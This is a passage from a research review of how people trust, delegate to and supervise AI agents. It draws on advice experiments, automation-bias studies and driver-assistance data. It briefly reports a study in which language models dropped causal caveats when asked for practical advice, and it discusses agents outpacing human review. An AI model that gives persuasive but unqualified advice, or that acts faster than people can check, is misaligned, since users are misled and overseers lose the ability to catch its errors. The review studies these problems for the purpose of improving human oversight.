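However, the effect may look different. People in advice experiments respond to a worse adviser by moving their estimates a little less towards the advice, and even the advisers with poor descriptions got about a third of the weight. The traveller has to either let the agent make the booking or not. A better description will change her decision only if it makes her willing to delegate, so it might have no effect on one user and a large effect on another.

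A misleading description is also more dangerous when the system acts. Schultze and colleagues note that people can tell very bad advice from very good advice even when they know nothing about the adviser, probably because very bad advice looks implausible. A traveller can dismiss a room price of €900 shown by an app described as expert, but if an agent with the same description pays €900, she finds out only after the money is spent.

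### When people prefer an algorithm

People often give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from other people, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed participants identical numbers and changed only the label. People who guessed a man's weight from a photograph gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 and 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and her co-authors also asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

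These participants compared an algorithm with other people, whereas the traveller usually has to choose between an agent and herself. Logg and colleagues tested both comparisons in a third experiment, in which 403 people forecast how one American state ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Half chose whether an algorithm's forecast or another participant's would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm. The other half chose between the algorithm's forecast and their own, and only 66% chose the algorithm.

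The researchers counted choices instead of measuring the weight of advice, because people can't take advice from themselves. Participants also chose before they had made an estimate or seen any information about the state. Those who picked the algorithm over themselves were relying on a judgement they hadn't seen and couldn't change, which is close to what the user of an autonomous agent does.

The preference weakened even though both groups had similar confidence in the algorithm, averaging 3.80 when the alternative was another participant and 3.72 when it was themselves. Their confidence in the alternative differed more, averaging 2.53 for another participant and 2.86 for themselves. An agent's maker could therefore improve people's opinion of the agent and still fail to persuade those who think they are good at the task.

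Expertise seems to have a similar effect. In a fourth experiment, 70 professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice from either source and forecast less accurately than lay people who received the algorithm's advice. An experienced accountant might likewise refuse to delegate tax returns to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

It would be risky to conclude that about two thirds of people will prefer an agent to themselves, because the participants knew nothing about the algorithm's past errors and were forecasting something with a correct answer. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Many of the tasks people give to agents involve taste as well as facts.

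### After the algorithm makes a mistake

People can become less willing to use an algorithm once they see how it performs. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, and some did both, seeing the correct answer after each forecast. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's.

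Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. In the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who saw their own errors remained about as confident in themselves.

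Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where people made almost twice as much error as the model, and again when participants had to choose between the model and another person. They call it algorithm aversion. It is consistent with algorithm appreciation, because Logg's participants received no feedback, and before receiving feedback, Dietvorst's participants preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

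An agent's user faces a similar decision. The participants committed to the model for ten forecasts in a row and could not veto any of them. In that sense the experiment was about delegation, and its results apply more directly to agents than results about the weight of advice do.

Participants learned the correct answer every time and could see exactly how wrong the model had been. An agent's user is less likely to get such feedback. The traveller will eventually notice a ticket for the wrong month, but if her agent pays €30 more than it needed to, she may never find out. Algorithm aversion requires people to see the errors, so it may not develop toward an agent whose errors the user can't see, however well or badly the agent performs.

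Forecasts also differ from bookings in how often they are wrong. Hardly any forecast of a percentile is exactly right, so 15 rounds of feedback meant about 15 visible errors. If a booking agent works 19 times out of 20, its user mostly sees it succeed. She might be more forgiving than participants in the forecasting experiments were, or a single ruined trip might outweigh all the successful bookings. Those experiments can't settle this, because participants could lose only a bonus of $10 or less.

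### A little control over the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. They asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a statistical model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use all of the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

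The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In another study, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People didn't use all the freedom they had, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. In a further study, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to keep using the model after learning how it had performed.

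This effect depends on people seeing each output and being able to change it before it is used. An agent can offer that only if it asks before acting. The traveller may be able to set a price limit beforehand or cancel the ticket afterwards, but neither lets them correct the date before the agent pays. It is unclear whether people would value those kinds of control as much.

Token control over an agent, such as a choice of seat, might persuade a traveller to use it without protecting her from its mistakes. If the agent is about to buy a ticket for the wrong month, she needs to be able to make a large change, and choosing a seat doesn't affect the date. The forecasters, by contrast, could adjust the same number that the model had produced. Keeping their adjustments small also helped them, because the model was better than they were and the limit stopped them from spoiling its forecasts.

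However, giving people more control over a system can make them more willing to use it without improving the results. In a task about airline passengers, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group replace up to 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. This raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't adjust the model.

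The effect might also be smaller with a real agent. The bargainers in the study by Zhu and colleagues used the Delegate almost as often as the Advisor, perhaps because editing the Advisor's offers took some of their limited time.

### One AI, several tasks

The forecasters used a model that did one task, but people may give a language-model agent several unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on three tasks with the same simulated AI, which was scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

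Biswas and colleagues define delegation as accepting the AI's output, which is narrower than delegating to an agent. When a participant let the AI plan a day trip, it produced an answer that was right or wrong, but it had no authority to book anything. Still, she couldn't average its answer with her own, as people can in the judge-advisor system, so her choice was closer to delegating to an agent than taking advice in that system is.

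Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points higher they estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing that the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore start the grammar questions with an estimate about 9 points higher than someone who finished at 60%. Similarly, a run of good restaurant bookings might make a user too willing to let an agent handle her tax records.

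The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and had separate accuracy levels. That seems harsh, since participants didn't know how the researchers had set the levels and could reasonably suspect that a system that does well at one job is well made in general. Carry-over is a problem mainly when the user has little chance to discover that the next task is different.

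Within each task, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence. In their model, the ideal change after each answer is

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n measures how firmly the person held her belief at the start. Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen nine answers (n = 9). If the first answer is wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.7)/(9 + 1) = −0.07, to 63%. Participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as the formula gives, which would leave her at about 66%.

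This slow updating is compatible with algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a model after seeing its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lost confidence in a model while remaining confident in human forecasters. They didn't show that people lost more confidence than the evidence justified. A person can underreact to an algorithm's errors and still react more strongly to them than to her own. She may also have started with unrealistic expectations of the algorithm, which she would then have reason to lower.

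Participants' beliefs about the AI predicted whether they let it answer. In a model that included both these beliefs and self-confidence, a 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of choosing the AI by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. This agrees with the third experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which the choice depended on both of the options being compared.

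The feedback again limits what this shows about agents. Biswas and colleagues gave participants the correct answer after every trial to measure learning. They argue that people can often check an AI's work, for instance by running code. But a user has little reason to use an agent if she must work out the right answer to every task to learn how good it is.

### How much carries over

There is a good case for applying much of this research to agents. People rely more on an adviser they think is competent, and they let an AI answer for them more often when they think it is accurate. The experiments on algorithm aversion asked people to give up control over a series of decisions. Many participants in judge-advisor studies choose either their own estimate or the adviser's, so that research also contains some evidence about choosing. An agent that asks before acting leaves its user as free to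 refuse as someone receiving advice.

The main objection is that people consider more than competence when they delegate. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants were much more willing to consult an AI advisor than to let an AI act in the same situation, and beliefs about competence alone can't easily explain that gap. The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues also suggests that other factors matter.

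Advice experiments also can't show how people respond to the risk of an unauthorised action, because the models in them can't act. A model that makes forecasts about students might be wrong about one of them, but it has no way to enrol her in a different school.

The experiments also didn't let people save effort by delegating, and that could make people more willing to delegate in practice than the results suggest. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose the model still had to enter their own forecasts, so they saved no work. Saving work is a large part of an agent's appeal. A traveller might reject an app's hotel recommendation but happily let an agent spend an hour comparing hotels.

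Because some of these differences encourage delegation and others discourage it, advice research is a poor guide to how many people will delegate. Even in the forecasting experiments, the share of people who chose an algorithm they couldn't adjust over their own forecasts was 32%, 47% or 66%, depending on the study. The research is more useful for predicting what will raise or lower delegation. More users should delegate to an agent if they come to believe it is more accurate, and fewer should if they become more confident in themselves.

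Research on advice-taking covers less of what happens after a person delegates a task. The person may stop watching, which makes automation bias relevant, the tendency to follow an automated aid or fail to check it. Advice experiments rarely capture this because the judge has to enter a final answer every time.

### What to measure instead

The simplest replacement for the weight of advice is the share of tasks a person delegates. Like an average weight, the overall share doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI in the right cases. Separate shares for tasks the agent would do better and tasks the person would do better are more informative.

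Suppose a user has 20 tasks, and the agent would do better on 12 of them. She delegates 9 of those 12 and 2 of the other 8, so she hands over 75% of the tasks she should and 25% of those she shouldn't. The difference of 50 percentage points measures how well she distinguishes between the two kinds of task. A user who picked 11 tasks at random would have the same overall delegation rate, 55%, but an expected difference of zero.

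To calculate this, researchers need to know how well the person and the agent would each have done on every task. The forecasting experiments collected everyone's own forecasts, including those that didn't count. With an agent, researchers could have people do every task themselves and run the agent on copies of the tasks, where its actions have no real effect. This would be expensive for long tasks, and people would have less reason to delegate if they had to do the work anyway. Researchers could avoid that by asking people to complete only a random sample of the tasks they had delegated.

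"Better" also has to include more than accuracy. Suppose a wrong booking costs the traveller €94, and she gets 2% of bookings wrong while the agent gets 5% wrong. The agent's extra mistakes cost her an average of 3% × €94 = €2.82 per booking. If the agent saves her 20 minutes per booking, and she values that time at €10, delegating is sensible even though the agent is less accurate. A researcher who compared only the error rates would wrongly conclude that she relied on it too much.

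To measure reliance on a continuous scale, researchers could offer a person agents with different error rates and find the highest rate at which she still delegates. They could also ask how much she would let an agent spend without consulting her. Separate limits, such as €50 for train tickets and nothing for flights, would show how her reliance varies by task, which a single score would not. Unlike the weight of advice, a spending limit doesn't require her to have an opinion about which ticket to buy.

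## Does research on automated decision aids predict how people supervise agents?

Research on automated decision aids is a fair guide to the kinds of mistakes people will make when they supervise agents, but a poor guide to how often they will make them. People tend to check reliable automation less over time, and they can lose practice at a job it does for them. Error rates may differ with agents because the participants in these experiments were mostly assigned to watch a screen for faults, while someone who has asked an agent to book a flight is probably doing something else.

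### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately. Complacency is inadequate monitoring of automation that runs by itself, as when a crew stops looking at the altitude because the autopilot is on. Automation bias is a similar failure to check aids that give advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of both and explained the two problems as related failures of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People who use agents are usually in this situation.

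Checking less isn't always a mistake. Suppose the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong, a wrong booking costs €94, and a careful check would catch four errors in five. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × €94 = €3.76 per booking. If the traveller values her time at €30 an hour, she should spend up to about seven and a half minutes on it. That justifies reading the date on the ticket but not repeating the whole search. Researchers need a standard for how much checking a task requires before they can call anyone complacent.

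### When doing nothing lets the error through

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. The table shows what happens to each kind of error when a system acts without asking. The example is the August ticket, with a strike that the airline has announced for the day of the flight.

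| The software's mistake | It only recommends | It acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong month | She buys the wrong ticket (commission) | It buys the wrong ticket and she doesn't catch it |
| Overlooks the strike | She doesn't look for strikes and buys the ticket (omission) | It buys the ticket and she doesn't look for strikes |

Users of an advisory system make an error of commission when they act on a bad recommendation, so inattention can protect them from it. When an agent acts alone, inattentive users let through both its wrong actions and its omissions by doing nothing. The older research on complacency, which studied people watching machines that were already running, is therefore more relevant to agents than most research on following advice.

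Errors in supervising agents are harder to study than errors in following advice, because an experimenter can count how many people accept a wrong recommendation but can't easily tell why a user left an agent's mistake alone.

### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

One experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), comes close to comparing advice with action. In it, 56 engineering students looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the student had to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair.

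The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan, so it was an agent that asks for approval before acting. The experimenters told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

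After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Six students with the diagnosing aid followed the wrong diagnosis (43%), as did seven with the recommending aid (50%) and five with the executing aid (36%). In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

The differences between the three aids amounted to one or two students and were not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could detect only a very large difference. It is good evidence that people accept wrong diagnoses from a reliable aid, but only weak evidence that it makes no difference whether the aid then acts.

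Manzey and colleagues also judged complacency by whether students checked the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. On average, the students opened 93.5% of these readings. Over time they stopped opening others that were useful but not essential, which seems sensible. Those with the executing aid were less thorough on the most complex faults, where verification meant intervening in the system and seeing what happened. They also took about 21 seconds to settle on a correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other aids, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses.

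Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, apparently without taking it in. Agent makers should therefore be wary of treating an opened confirmation email as proof that the user checked the booking.

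In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. The results suggested that some people check too little, some look at the relevant information without noticing that it contradicts the aid, and others notice the contradiction but follow the aid anyway. A log of what an agent did could help people who check too little because checking is laborious. It would be less help to people who read an entry showing a mistake and carry on.

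### The lumberjack effect

The executing aid had a separate drawback, which appeared in the final part of the first experiment, when all the students had to manage faults by hand again. Those who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, probably because they had been practising throughout. Those who had used the executing aid did slightly worse than at the start. They could still diagnose faults, but they were out of practice at the part of the job the aid had done for them.

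More automation helps while it works and does more damage when it fails. Human factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or a larger share of the same stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

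The studies rarely reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study, treating them as tied unless they differed significantly. It then measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies) and −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (nine studies). Situation awareness, roughly knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, also tended to fall (−0.29). So did the workload people reported (−0.24), though the workload results varied a good deal between studies.

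These figures measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not the size of the effect. With a tau of −0.34, recovery from a failure could take two seconds longer or two minutes longer.

### Where the losses start

According to the meta-analysis, the losses become marked when a system goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six studies that included both kinds of system, tau averaged +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

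If that is right, a lot of advice already falls on the wrong side of the boundary. An app that lists fares and journey times lets the traveller choose, but one that recommends the 6:50 has chosen for her. The change from listing options to recommending one would then matter more than the change from recommending a ticket to having an agent buy it.

But the −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six studies appear to have contributed a result for performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory and used the capsule simulator. In the study with four groups of students, only the executing aid caused a loss. The other study compared a diagnosing aid with an executing aid and tested nothing in between, so it can't show which step caused the loss. For people who have to take over after a failure, execution may be the decisive step after all.

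The evidence that selection matters is better for cases where the system is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with pilots whose aircraft iced up in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse with either one than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Similarly, in a study of military command decisions, wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific decision.

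So a recommendation can impair people's judgement before any machine acts on it, and people seem to lose practice when a machine carries out the task for them. An agent that asks for approval before acting could have both effects.

An older experiment complicates this. It used an earlier version of the capsule task to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them in time. People with the second aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better after a complete failure. Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto period gave everyone a fixed time to check, with nothing to gain by hurrying, and that practice effects also made the comparison harder to interpret. Still, the shoppers in *When Interfaces "Act for You"* also looked back and forth more when the assistant acted. Perhaps people who are present watch a machine more closely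 when it is about to act.

### Experts and complex systems

Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and critics doubt that the results apply to professionals in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it.

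Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve broke, while the automation that guided operators through their procedures kept working, and it would be no surprise if good automation helped people deal with a broken valve. They also note that the study didn't measure routine performance and may have had too few crews, and that operators' ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the prediction. But they concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open.

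The objection applies to agents too. An agent that can rebook flights makes an airline's cancellation easier to handle, but if the agent misreads a date, the traveller has to discover the mistake without its help. The lumberjack effect concerns only failures of the agent itself, and an experiment that tested only cancelled flights would make supervising an agent look easier than it is.

In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning raised the more basic doubt that laboratory results can't predict how people will perform with complex systems, because these differ in kind from simple ones. Their argument has some force for language-model agents. The simulated capsule had nine possible malfunctions, which the students had spent hours learning to recognise, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose agent might fail.

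### Newer evidence from language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But the report's evidence that people overlook problems a system fails to flag comes from older automation in settings such as aviation. Research on newer AI has mostly studied assisted decisions, where a person still gives the final answer.

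*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping human judges who could see the output of an AI that was usually but not always right, and found that useful help was difficult to give. Wheeler and colleagues cite a finding that knowledge workers with more confidence in AI report putting less effort into critical thinking. That resembles complacency, but the effort was self-reported.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to agents most directly. It argues, without an experiment of its own, that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts and get less practice at judging the work. The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which operators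 become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

The students who used the executing aid lost only a little skill, and only at controlling the system by hand. That loss is much narrower than a general decline in critical thinking. Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger point about beginners, who may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise an agent. An experiment can't detect this problem if it first trains every participant for hours.

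A closer replication would give two groups the same language model with the same planted error. The model would recommend in one group and act in the other, and people in both groups would be free to do something else while it worked. Without results from such a study, the 36% to 50% of students who followed the capsule's wrong diagnosis shouldn't be used as an estimate for agents.

### Explanations

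One remedy from research on decision aids is to have the system explain itself. But explanations can make people rely on an AI more without making their joint decisions more accurate, because people also follow the AI when it is wrong.

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a booking app displays "I read 8/6 as 6 August", a traveller who meant 8 June can spot the mistake in a second. But to check a claim that the 6:50 offers the best balance of price and convenience, she would have to repeat the search.

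Language models can also give persuasive reasons based on weak evidence. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models pointed out this limitation in at least 92% of responses. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Asking them to reconsider from a causal perspective restored the caution in most cases. The study didn't test whether readers were misled, but a user who sees only a first answer without the caution has no hint that they should ask about causation.

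A person normally gets an explanation before she accepts or rejects what the system proposes. If an agent acts without asking, the explanation comes with the result or after it. It can then help her decide whether to undo the action, if that is still possible, and instruct the agent better next time. For example, a traveller who learns that her agent read a date as month first can tell it to put the day first from now on.

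### Making people think first

A second remedy is to make people stop and think, using interventions called cognitive forcing functions. These began in medicine and aviation, with tools such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". An AI system might require people to make their own decision before they see its answer, or to say why the answer might be wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026), however, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, and it mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. When a prompt appears too often, people start to dismiss it.

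Cognitive forcing depends on the decision checkpoint even more than explanations do, because the system has to wait while the person thinks. An agent that acts alone doesn't wait, and a designer who adds a pause and requires an answer turns it into an agent that asks before acting.

Users can do some of the thinking before they hand over a task. A booking agent could ask the traveller to type the day of the week as well as the date. If she entered "Monday 8/6" and the agent read the date as 6 August, which is a Thursday, the software could detect the conflict before spending any money. Like deciding before seeing an AI's answer, this records what she wants independently of what the agent proposes. But it catches only the mistakes that somebody anticipated.

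Training also remains useful without the checkpoint. In related experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who hadn't. In their own second experiment, seeing the aid fail had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. A booking agent could offer similar training by having a new user review a practice itinerary that contains a wrong date. The students used their aid only for hours, so the effect might not last for a traveller who may use her agent for years.

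Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and teach them to recognise their own fatigue. That is reasonable advice for a company with a team of reviewers, but a traveller using an agent to book her own flight has nobody to take over from her.

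## Do drivers trust warnings more than systems that brake or steer?

Drivers say they trust a warning slightly more than a system that steers for them, but they are at least as likely to leave automatic steering switched on. How well a particular system works seems to matter more than whether it warns or acts.

Cars offer an unusually close comparison of advice and action, because the same sensors can detect the same hazard and the carmaker decides how the car responds. If a driver drifts towards the edge of her lane, one car beeps, another gently turns the wheel but lets her override it, and a third could take away her control of the steering until the danger has passed. Drivers also have more to lose than the people who shopped or bargained with an AI for small stakes.

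### Beeps, nudges and brakes

Forward collision warning sounds an alarm or flashes a light when the car is likely to hit the vehicle ahead, and the driver has to brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself. Adaptive cruise control also monitors the vehicle ahead, but it is meant for ordinary driving. The driver sets a speed, and the car slows down when it needs to keep its distance.

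Lane departure warning alerts a driver who starts to leave her lane without signalling. Active lane keeping, which carmakers sell under several names, steers the car back, usually with a force the driver can overpower. Side-view assist indicates when a vehicle is in the next lane, where the driver might not see it.

Emergency braking resembles a fully autonomous agent, since nobody has to approve it. Lane keeping is more like an agent that acts unless vetoed, except that the driver vetoes it by steering against it while it is acting. Both are backups for someone who is still driving. Cruise control comes closer to delegation, because it takes over a job the driver would otherwise do.

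### Trust after days or weeks of driving

In 2016, 54 employees of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, used four new car models as their own for up to several weeks, driving 33,584 miles in total. They then rated each system on five statements, including one about whether it was dependable, and researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −2 (strong distrust) to +2 (strong trust).

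| System | What it does | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist | Informs or warns | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns | 0.71 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping | Steers | 0.20 |

Drivers had the least trust in the system that steers. However, the two lane systems are the only pair that differ mainly in whether they warn or act, and the difference in trust between them fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Drivers trusted cruise control, which acts, about as much as collision warning.

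Even the lane comparison is imperfectly matched, because all four models had the warning but only the Audi and the Honda steered. One of the five statements was also about whether the system's actions would have a harmful outcome. Harm is easier to imagine from a moving steering wheel than from a beep, so part of the gap may reflect how bad a failure could be rather than how often drivers expected one.

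Trust differed more between car models than between the two lane systems. Trust in cruise control averaged 0.93 in the Infiniti and 0.30 in the Honda, whose drivers complained that it changed speed late and harshly. Trust in side-view assist averaged 1.23 in the Honda, which showed a camera image, and 0.58 in the Infiniti, which gave false alerts about guardrails and mailboxes. Both gaps are about twice the 0.33 gap between the lane systems. A poor warning can apparently reduce trust as much as switching from warning to steering does.

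The employees worked for a road-safety organisation and had agreed to keep the systems on, so other drivers might have answered differently. They also didn't rate automatic braking separately from collision warning, so we don't know how much they trusted a car to brake for them.

Verberne, Ham and Midden (2012), in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, compared advice and action more directly, though their 61 participants only read descriptions of three versions of adaptive cruise control. One version told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate, another braked and accelerated itself while giving the same information, and the third did so without giving any information. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.78 for the version that only informed, 4.10 for the one that acted and informed, and 3.65 for the one that only acted.

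Acting therefore lowered trust even when the driver got the same information. The information closed 0.45 points of the 1.13-point gap in trust between the first version and the third, or about 40%. In the shopping experiment, a preview removed the whole trust penalty. The results may differ because shoppers used the assistant and saw its plan, while participants in this study had to imagine a car. On a separate measure, participants rated the version that acted and informed no less acceptable than the one that only informed.

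Verberne and colleagues also varied the system's goals. Participants ranked comfort, fuel economy and speed. Half read about systems with the same priorities as their own, and the rest read about systems with the reverse order. Average trust was 4.40 with shared priorities and 3.95 with opposed ones. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, but the idea matters for agents. A traveller who wants a short journey has reason to distrust an agent that always looks for the lowest fare, even if it reliably finds one.

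### Systems that drivers switch off

Drivers can reject warnings as firmly as they reject systems that brake or steer. Researchers checked cars brought in for servicing at two Honda dealerships in Virginia and found that only 32% had lane departure warning switched on. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that just one of the 184 cars had forward collision warning switched off. Both systems only warn, so a dislike of machines that act can't explain the difference.

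The likely reason is annoyance. Collision warnings are rare in normal driving, but many people change lanes without signalling, and a lane warning may sound each time, even though the driver already knows she is changing lanes.

The move from warning to steering seems to have made lane systems more popular. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that about 87% of 2,384 cars observed at dealerships near Washington, DC, in 2023 had a lane system switched on, compared with 51% in a similar study in 2016. Over the same period, the share of cars that could steer as well as warn rose from 44% to 99%.

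Most of the newer cars let drivers choose between the warning and the steering function, and that choice is a better test of trust than a questionnaire. Among the 2,362 cars with both, 76% had the steering function on, 11% had the warning on but the steering off, and the rest had both off. Leaving the steering on also shows more reliance than leaving a warning on, because a driver can ignore a beep but has to resist a force on the wheel.

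Some of those drivers may never have made a choice. The share of cars with steering on ranged from 35% for Ford to 97% for Mazda, and differences in trust alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The controls also have an effect, as lane systems were 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to turn them off through a settings menu instead of with a button. Factory settings may matter too. Cox and colleagues suggest that they explain some of the differences between carmakers in the use of speed warnings.

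A direct comparison of cars that only warn with cars that also steer suggests the same thing, but the 2023 sample had only 22 warning-only cars, 13 of which had the warning on. The 2016 study had a more even mix of the two types, and cars that could steer were 35% more likely to have their lane system on than those that could only warn.

Figures for automatic braking are harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues found it turned on in 93% of cars, but that covers only the 293 cars in which drivers could change the setting permanently. Carmakers have mostly removed this option or made the braking turn back on whenever the car starts. Drivers who can't turn a system off rely on it whether or not they trust it.

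Switching a system off doesn't always show distrust, either. In a Swedish survey from March 2021, reported in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson asked drivers which systems they had and which they used. Among owners of each system, similar shares didn't use lane departure warning (24%) and lane keeping, which steers (28%), but only 4% didn't use automatic emergency braking.

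Many drivers who used lane keeping had sometimes turned it off when they would have liked to use it, 48% because of the weather and 45% because of glare. Turning off a camera-based system in a snowstorm is a sign of well-calibrated trust. The researchers recruited respondents through a Facebook advertisement, and most were men who liked driver assistance, so the percentages may not apply to Swedish drivers in general. But the reasons show why an observer at a dealership can't tell how much drivers trust a system from whether it is switched on. It would help to ask drivers when and why they changed the setting, and to count separately those who keep the warning but reject the steering.

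### Where drivers keep their hands

Drivers who supervise an automated car can also show distrust by keeping their hands close to the controls. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) analysed videos of 25 people in a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself. The car behaved identically for everyone, but some participants were told to supervise it actively, and others that it would handle everything unless it asked them to take over.

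Petkac and colleagues scored hand positions from 1 (resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top). The active supervisors averaged 3.60 and the others 2.45, although the two groups gave similar answers on trust questionnaires. The researchers conclude that the active supervisors trusted the car less and that questionnaires may miss this difference.

A simpler explanation is that the experimenters had told the active supervisors to keep their hands on the wheel. People's behavior with a machine is good evidence of reliance only if they were free to act differently. Hand position also had little relationship with the questionnaire scores. The exception was among the people who could relax, where those who held their hands higher reported less distrust, the opposite of what the measure assumes.

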